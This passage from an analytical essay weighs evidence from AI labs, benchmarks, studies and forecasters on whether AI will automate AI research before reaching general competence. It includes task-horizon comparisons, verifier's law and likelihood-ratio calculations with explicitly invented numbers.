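Google DeepMind's account is the least dramatic. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the company's internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

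This pattern matches what the calculation predicts for a company where AI does much of the coding and little else. A company also releases only a few major models a year, and each score is uncertain, so a finding of "no significant speed-up" doesn't rule out a modest one of 1.2 or 1.3 times.

In an interview a few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true if AI has replaced some human effort without changing the overall trend, or if its contribution grew after the company collected its data for October. The safety report deserves more weight because it describes measurements, while the interview gives one executive's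 impression.

The differences between the companies may be partly real, perhaps because Anthropic uses AI better than Google DeepMind does. But the figures also measure different things. METR compared rates of improvement in finished models, OpenAI's success rates cover delegated tasks, and Google DeepMind looked at both its models and its code. The clearest disagreement is between two capability indices. Google DeepMind's kept rising at a steady rate, while Anthropic's rose 1.9 times as fast as before.

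### Benchmark horizons and horizons at work

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents do inside these companies. Naam used METR's trend to estimate a task horizon from the benchmark index score of each company's model, then compared it with the horizon on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

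Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Agents are apparently dependable on the job only for tasks that take a person a few minutes, much shorter than the tasks they can complete on benchmarks.

Naam blames the bias of benchmarks towards clear-cut problems over the messier ones that fill a working day.

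Naam responds to three objections from readers in an addendum. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong basis for the comparison. Converting an index score into a task horizon does add error, but only a very large error could produce a factor of 33 by itself.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of the other two companies, but this can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with what benchmarks imply for its own models. Horizons inside Anthropic could still be much longer, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

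The third objection, that some of the delegated tasks are impossible, is more damaging. METR removes broken tasks from its benchmark, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that turns out to be impossible. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A few such requests can therefore shorten the 80% horizon drastically, even if the agent is no less capable. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation fairly well. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's tasks the ratio is only about five. Success at OpenAI seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so many of the failures probably have little to do with length.

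The two horizons may also rest on different measures of human time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and in its small test these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. OpenAI's researchers presumably judge a task by how long it would take them or a colleague. If so, a one-hour task at OpenAI might count as 5 to 18 hours at METR, and the factor of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7.

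A gap of that size would still matter, because it would mean agents are noticeably less dependable on real research than on benchmarks. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Differences in how people count hours can't easily explain the slower growth, since they should affect June and October alike. Impossible tasks might explain it, because they limit how much a better agent can raise the success rate.

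### Strong assistance, with some parts automated

None of these companies has shown that AI can do an AI researcher's whole job. People choose the goals and judge the results at OpenAI, and they contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind. Brinsa describes METR's findings about Anthropic as mainly about AI helping people do research, although Anthropic staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training. AI has automated pieces of the job, such as checking on a training run, and helps substantially with much of the rest.

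Assistance on this scale could still become automation without an obvious turning point. Lorica reports that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the pace of progress alone doesn't show whether people or AI are making the decisions. A laboratory could improve its models twice as fast as before whether people choose the experiments and AI runs them all, or AI does both.

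Better data could separate these cases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Kaplan's essay adds pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, with lower values being better. Training on tasks like those in benchmarks distorts this measure less than it distorts benchmark scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves, but a loss curve can't show whether a person or a machine had the idea that lowered the loss. To show that, a laboratory would have to record who proposed each change it adopted and who decided to keep it.

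The evidence slightly supports the view that AI will automate research before it reaches general competence. Agents are already changing how AI research is done, while the same generation of models can't yet meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. However, agents have so far helped mostly with well-defined tasks, and the people directing them supply the judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations.

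Faster AI research would also make it matter less whether automated research or general competence comes first. The resulting models are general-purpose products, so doubling the pace should bring forward competence at office work as well as at research, at least where the training carries over. If automated research would have come four years before general competence, the doubled pace would cut that lead to two years.

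## Correcting for the tasks that are easy to check

Faster AI research will help with office work only if gains on tasks that a program can check carry over to tasks that it can't. Most of the evidence about whether AI will automate research before it reaches general competence also depends on whether gains carry over. The record leans towards checkable tasks because companies train models on tasks where a program can check the answers, and researchers build benchmarks from tasks they can score.

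The training does make models better at tasks that are easy to check. Mathematics and AI research contain more of these tasks than typical office work does, so models improve faster at research early on, but that progress may stall once only the hard-to-check parts remain. A forecaster who extends the early trend in a straight line will expect automated research too soon.

Filling a benchmark with checkable tasks can raise a model's score without changing what the model can do. Suppose an agent does 90% of checkable work well and 20% of the rest, and 30% of a researcher's job is checkable. The agent does 41% of the job well, but it would score 83% on a benchmark in which 90% of the tasks are checkable. Benchmarks of office work have the same flaw, so automated research and general competence both look closer than they are. Automated research looks closer still if research tasks are easier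 to turn into tests than office tasks, as they have been in mathematics and programming.

Agents attempting the 18 real software tasks in METR's *Research Update* (2025) often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham argued in *RIP classic reasoning benchmarks. What's next?* (2026) that new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who are better than the models. Giving up easy grading is expensive because someone must pay experts to grade every new model's answers.

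### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the link between checking and progress a name in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. According to verifier's law, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Wei lists five properties that help:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one takes seconds.
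3. A computer can check many at once.
4. The check closely tracks real quality.
5. The check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The value of a new diet is hard to check. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is healthy. Preparation can make some tasks easier to check, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considers verifiability the best predictor of what AI will master, because it lets a model practise.

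AI has progressed further in mathematics and code than in open-ended research and messy office work, which broadly fits Wei's claim. But individual cases are a better test of that claim than Wei's own evidence, which is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that virtually all the popular ones are easy to check. If hard-to-check tasks rarely become benchmarks, the solved ones will be easy to check whether or not that helped AI solve them.

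| Task | Easy to check? | Result | Fits the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving stated conjectures | Yes | Several famous ones settled in 2026 | Yes |
| Writing open-ended research papers | No | None of 135 met the scientists' conditions | Yes |
| WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems | Yes | Steady progress, with no speed-up | No |
| Improving at a board game by replaying it | Yes | Little sign of it by July 2026 | Partly |
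| Freelance projects | No | Best score up from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | No |

WeirdML suggests that making a task easy to check helps little unless companies train on that kind of task. The board game is a weaker exception, because the law is about training and a model's network doesn't change between games. Models improved quickly at freelance work even though people had to judge the results, perhaps because the models had better tools or because a program can check parts of the work.

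Checking also helps while an agent works. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt explains that an agent that can check its own work writes a set of tests and keeps correcting its program until they pass, so it can usually recover from a bad decision. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on such software tasks, when they need few new ideas, to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but revised that estimate to about 20 times.

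METR's tasks have automatic scores too, so easy scoring can't be the whole explanation. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most between tasks that an agent can check for itself and tasks that only its developers can check. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller. These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on informal trials. If they are right, proofs and software ports are among the least transferable results in the record, because the agent could reliably check its work throughout.

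### Where progress sped up

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had accelerated since 2023. For each of four measures of capability, it compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

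Progress sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on METR's task horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and on an index of mathematics benchmarks. The trend on each was best described by one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line gave the best predictions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

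The three measures are not independent, because the general index and the mathematics index share some mathematics tests. The WeirdML result is also uncertain, since it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. WeirdML's rules may also have affected the result, because they give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated on training for those conditions. Epoch AI's warning that the gains were mainly in programming and mathematics therefore applies to the speed-up itself, which may have been much smaller in work that is harder to check.

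### One factor behind many scores

The bias would matter less if abilities rose together, because progress in mathematics would then be a fair sign of progress elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for this pattern.

Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 30, 50 and 70 in coding. On a chart with one axis for each test, the three points lie on a straight line, so a single number, a model's position along the line, gives both its scores. Real scores are scattered around a line, so the analysis finds the line along which they spread out most, then the next such line at right angles to it. With 39 benchmarks the chart has 39 dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

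In Epoch AI's data, the first line accounted for about half the variation. The benchmarks that counted most towards it had broadly similar weights in the same direction, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others. A second, barely significant pattern separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. The models at the agentic extreme were all versions of Claude, which is why the pattern is called "Claudiness".

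The common factor accounts for only half the variation, so automated research and general competence may not be two levels on one scale. If they were, a difference of 7 points between them would put the milestones six months apart, at 14 points a year. The common factor may also be partly an effect of release dates. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields and 0.79 within the same field, but cautions that comparing models released years apart raises some of its correlations. Such models will rank in the same order on almost any test, just as children's heights and vocabularies are correlated because both grow with age.

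The analysis also compares models only with one another. If no model can detect when its plan has failed, that weakness causes no variation between models, so it doesn't appear in the results. And since every benchmark needs a way to score answers, the factor might be an ability to do tasks that can be scored.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, companies work on each skill separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Automated research and general competence should arrive close together in the deep world. In the contingent world, the order depends on which skills companies can improve by spending money, and research judgement is hard to improve that way. Claude's profile was slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had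 concentrated on coding agents and Claude's advanced mathematics had not improved to match. Claude has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but that could have come from general improvement or from more work on mathematics.

### Surges or a gradual rise

Some evidence of broad improvement comes from work that people judged. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could take over tasks. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a kind of task to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at almost everything.

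A team from the research group MIT FutureTech released the study in April and revised it in July. The team took 6,648 text-based tasks from a US government list of what each occupation involves, with up to two worked-out examples of each, and gave every example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings, passing an answer if they thought a manager would accept it without edits.

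Answers passed 60% of the time, and the length of the task made little difference. Making a task ten times longer would lower the pass rate from 60% to about 53%. On the tasks in METR's original study, the team estimates that the same change would lower it to about 34%. Newer models were better by about the same amount at every length. The leading models improved quickly, from passing 60% of 90-minute tasks in spring 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

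These results also show how misleading a task horizon can be. The study's data imply that horizons double every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure, yet the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. When task length hardly affects success, a small rise in the success rate lengthens the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to track the success rate.

Verifier's law does badly here:

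| Kind of work | Pass rate | Average human time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

Computing and mathematics came out below average, and science lower still. Longer tasks explain part of this, accounting for roughly five of the eight points between computing and office support on the study's overall curve. The format probably explains more. Models had to answer in at most 700 words from a self-contained prompt, so a model writing code couldn't run it and fix the errors. That removed the advantage Greenblatt considers most important.

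The format also removed much of what makes office work hard, such as hunting through files or guessing what a manager left out. GPT-4 had selected tasks where AI could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and the raters judged how an answer read, not whether it later proved right. The study is good evidence that AI is improving broadly at short written work, which weakly supports the view that the two milestones will arrive close together. It provides little evidence about projects that last for weeks.

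### Does checked training improve unchecked work?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, using either imitation of a stronger model's solutions or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

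| Model | Mathematics | Conversation, instructions and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 45.7% |
| After imitation | 49.8% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 53.2% |

Training by imitation improved mathematics but weakened other abilities, while reinforcement learning improved both. But the tests in the last column also had right answers, so the gains transferred from one kind of checkable task to another.

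Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to the real question by testing open-ended conversation. They trained small models either on mathematics with an answer key or on chat requests with a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to predict which answers they will like. The results for one model with 4 billion parameters were:

| Training | Mathematics test | Chat test |
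|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with an answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checked answers improved conversation, but less than half as much as training on conversation. More checked data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since a comparable model trained on 46 times as many checked questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3%. Training without any answer key improved mathematics almost as much as training with one. Checking answers may therefore be less essential than verifier's law suggests, at least for bringing out abilities a model already has.

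AI judges scored the chat test, and they may favor the same style of answer as the reward model does. A second judge gave much lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. Yin and colleagues studied single replies from small models and did not test long projects.

Preferences between chat answers are easy to collect, but few people can say which of two research plans is better, and it may take years to find out whether they were right. Researchers are trying other ways to reward open-ended work. A rubric breaks quality into a list of conditions, so an answer that meets seven of ten might earn a reward of 0.7. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) bases rewards on reference answers, and *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. Each method requires someone to make part of the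 judgement in advance, but working out what a good answer would contain is often the hard part of a new research question.

An AI judge can grade work without that preparation, but it may reward the wrong things. When the Center for AI Safety tried one on GPT-5.5's freelance projects, it passed nearly three times as many as people did, so training a model on its verdicts would mostly have rewarded work that people reject.

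*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that some tasks look uncheckable only because current attempts are so bad. Its author had 12 models reproduce an early AI safety experiment and scored the results against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, though the number of requirements models met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Someone checking only for overall success in 2023 would have found almost nothing to distinguish one attempt from another. This is a good reason to look at partial scores, but the experiment came from a published paper, so people already knew what a correct version needed.

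Training on tasks with checkable answers can clearly help with some other tasks, but we don't yet know whether training on proofs and code teaches a frontier model to choose a worthwhile question or abandon a bad one. Greenblatt's impression is that this kind of judgement improves substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities and carries over poorly between fields.

### Which results to discount

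A result gives the strongest evidence about work that is checked in the same way. How much to discount it for other work depends on what kept the agent from going wrong.

| Check | Examples | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could test its work as it went | Lean proofs, software ports, search against a score | Count it only towards work that has such a test |
| A program scored the finished work | SWE-bench, most of METR's tasks | Treat it as an upper limit for work that people judge |
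| People judged the finished work | Shadow evaluations, freelance projects | Make no discount for checking, but look for partial progress behind a fail |

No single percentage works for the middle row. For code, halving is a reasonable start, because maintainers rejected so many of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Greenblatt thought task horizons were two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal work than on METR's tasks, while Naam's later comparison gave factors more than ten times as large. Dividing a horizon by any number in that range would imply false precision.

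To judge whether research automation comes first, it is better to compare research with other work that is about as easy to check. Comparing the Riemann proof with a cluttered chart confuses the difference between research and office work with a difference in how easily each can be checked. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect physics results and its failures at tax assignments are a fairer comparison, because both kinds of problem have largely definite answers. Some of the lead in research therefore remains after the correction, but very little remains where people set the standard. Neither the agents' research papers nor the leading models' work for Epoch AI met that standard.

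## Combining the evidence into a judgement about order

Forecasters who have seen the same proofs, task horizons and rejected papers disagree by more than a decade about when AI will do all the work people do. Most of them forecast dates rather than order, and an early date for one milestone doesn't settle which comes first. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2028 might expect general competence in 2027 or in 2035.

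### Four readings of the same record

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In August 2026 its most bullish member, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought a company would probably have one in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

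Their best argument is that the feedback loop has visibly started. From METR's assessment of Anthropic, they calculate that AI alone has made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. When they extend the trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, in a straight line, it reaches the milestone in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

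Taste is the weak point, because the direct evidence on it is poor. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI designed for them were useful. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied task horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

This reading puts the automation of research first, perhaps by only months. But beating every expert is a much higher bar than general competence, so AI could match a capable adult well before then, and possibly before it automates research. The forecast would look worse if Anthropic's progress slowed again. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the yearly rise in the company's capability index went from about 15 points to about 29. A return to 15 while its staff used ever more AI would suggest that the feedback loop between AI use and AI progress is weak.

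The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has become less sceptical. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubted that companies could be close to a human-like learner if they still had to train models separately to use a browser or Excel (Patel, 2025). Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026).

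The mathematics results did much to change Patel's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company can use a training recipe that works without knowing why. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented two years earlier.

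In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't do the job of Patel's video editor. But Patel expects narrow progress in AI research to come first and to produce generally capable models within about a year. Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure of success that models can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters a new video game.

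Patel also cites a pretraining study done with a Princeton student. The study found that better data had contributed more than better network designs since 2019, mostly through improved filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so an automated researcher might manage it too. This is a decent answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for a video editor's judgement, which a model could lack even if it predicted text very well.

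Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence across all fields. If so, automated research could come many years earlier. Outsiders can also test Patel's analogy with mathematics. By Owen and Bye's measure, the best agents have reached 15% of the gain from a technique that human AI researchers devised. If the analogy holds, that share should soon rise sharply. A year of new models with little change would be strong evidence against the analogy.

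Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They differ mainly over the "software-only singularity", in which the accelerating loop that Erdil and Barnett doubted produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months, with no extra chips and hardly any new data. Erdil still thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this. An anecdote from Wiblin supports Erdil's view: a researcher said that some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet the extra productivity has only kept the field moving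 at roughly the same pace.

Erdil's dates are compatible with any order. In 2025 Erdil and Barnett argued that general competence would come first, and two of Erdil's predictions for 2027 would fit that order if they came true: AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The clearest evidence against Erdil's late dates would be a laboratory whose research kept accelerating for a year or two without added chips. An automated laboratory whose AI still couldn't learn an unfamiliar video game would be evidence against general competence coming first.

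Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (who also worked on the shadow evaluations) expect automation to be slow and uneven. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which transformed the economy but stayed under human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than the technology does. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that recursive self-improvement could overturn this view, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

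Their best evidence is what happened to programmers. In a September note, Narayanan points out that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code and still need software engineers. AI takes over the tasks people can specify, and people do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify.

Much of this concerns how fast organisations adopt AI, and that has no bearing on which ability AI acquires first. The part about open-ended tasks is relevant, and it is consistent with the two milestones arriving together, since office work is also full of such tasks. It is uncertain whether the chasm is growing. Wiblin observed in July that no evaluation could show whether AI was improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, so they may well produce the evidence against their own view, and several acceptances from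 expert reviewers would be enough.

Track records somewhat favour people who predict early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Skilled generalist forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But these scores only measure predictions of speed, so they don't show who is right about whether AI will automate research before it reaches general competence.

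### A calculation with invented numbers

Likelihood ratios can combine evidence that points in different directions. The two hypotheses here are that AI automates research first and that it reaches general competence first. The ratio for each piece of evidence is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the proofs of 2026 had a 60% chance of happening under the first hypothesis and a 30% chance under the second. The ratio would be 2, so the proofs would double the odds that research comes first. A ratio below 1 would reduce those odds.

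Nobody has measured these ratios. The ones below are invented, and they start from even odds.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on science-first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1 |
| Mathematics: 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved in six months | 2 | 2 |
| Coding and horizons: tasks of about a working week | 1.5 | 3 |
| Open-ended research: none of 135 papers met the scientists' conditions | 0.5 | 1.5 |
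| Everyday work: no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Odds of 2.25 to 1 give a 69% probability (2.25 / 3.25) that research comes first. Coding gets a low ratio partly because it is unclear how long a horizon AI would need to automate a company's programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

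The 69% is too high if mathematics and coding are one piece of evidence. Companies improved both by rewarding answers that a program could check. Before anyone knew that this method worked, success at coding might have had a 60% chance in a science-first world and a 40% chance in a generality-first one, which gives the likelihood ratio of 1.5. Once the proofs have shown that the method works, success at coding is perhaps 90% likely in both worlds, so its ratio is 1. Mathematics and coding then have a combined ratio of 2, which lowers the final odds to 1.5 and the probability of a science-first world to 60%.

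The definition of research makes a bigger difference. Suppose AI also has to choose its own questions. The agents that failed at open-ended research got their questions or directions from people, so they are further from meeting this definition than the old one, and their failure might count 0.2 instead of 0.5. The odds become 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6, or about 38%, so the change in definition alone reverses which outcome is more likely.

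A stricter definition of general competence has the opposite effect. If AI had to match specialists in every trade, its failures at everyday work might count as a factor of 3. With the original factor of 0.5 for open-ended research, the probability that AI automates research first would be 75%.

Starting odds also matter a great deal. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves one person from 25% to 33% and another from 75% to 82%. They could agree on every number in the table and still expect opposite orders. Kokotajlo and Erdil could likewise agree on the table and still expect different dates, because they mainly disagree about whether automated AI research would be self-reinforcing, which nothing in the table tests.

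### When both wait for the same ability

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that both milestones depend on the same missing ability. To add this as a third hypothesis, we give all three equal starting probabilities and assign a number to how well each predicts the evidence. The numbers in this table are also invented, with generality-first set to 1 throughout as the baseline.

| Evidence | Science-first | Generality-first | About the same time |
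|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Failure at open-ended research | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure at everyday work | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Product | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Probability | 32% | 21% | 47% |

Science-first is still 1.5 times as likely as generality-first. The earlier 60% was the probability that research automation comes first, assuming that either it or general competence clearly does. The third hypothesis does well because a single weakness, such as not noticing one's own mistakes, predicts both kinds of failure. But its lead is fragile, because it would only tie with science-first, at 37.5% each, if it predicted the mathematics and coding results no better than generality-first does.

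Wiblin's candidates for the missing ability include coping with situations far from the training data and learning from few examples. Office work and laboratory research both seem to require these. Kokotajlo would disagree that AI needs them first, and expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI has automated AI research. On that view, automated researchers can start work without being able to learn efficiently, and will invent a way to do it. This may be the most important disagreement about order, and we can't yet settle it from the record. As Wiblin says, nobody knows how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself without people. Huge numbers of fast AI researchers might make up for being mediocre at parts of the job.

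"About the same time" also needs a definition. Suppose AI automates AI research in March 2027 and the models it builds reach general competence that December. Anyone who counts a gap of under a year as a tie would have to include this case, even though automated research led to the general competence.

### Four common mistakes

People often count the same evidence twice. METR's estimate for Anthropic was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project, and it is also the first piece of evidence in Patel's November essay, so their changes of mind don't independently confirm each other. Several of the AI Futures Project's methods also use data from Anthropic, as does an extrapolation by Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. If Anthropic's index exaggerates its progress, several of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

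Scores also go out of date within months. The best ARC-AGI-3 score reached 99.9% in September, so an article from the spring is now badly misleading about how well AI handles unfamiliar games. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, then raised this to about 75% in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so its original length is no longer a good reason to think that people will never understand it. Old failures need the most care, since a newer model may already have overcome them.

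Narayanan warns that delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process and making faster progress are all different things. Patel notes that, by Anthropic's account, Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0% when Narayanan discussed it in September.

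The last mistake is to treat a company's announcement as a measurement. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than its staff took in 64% of cases. Wiblin points out that the staff already thought they had gone wrong in those cases. Where they thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20%. AI judges decided which direction was better in both sets of cases. Company claims still have some value, though. Todd found that developments AI leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.
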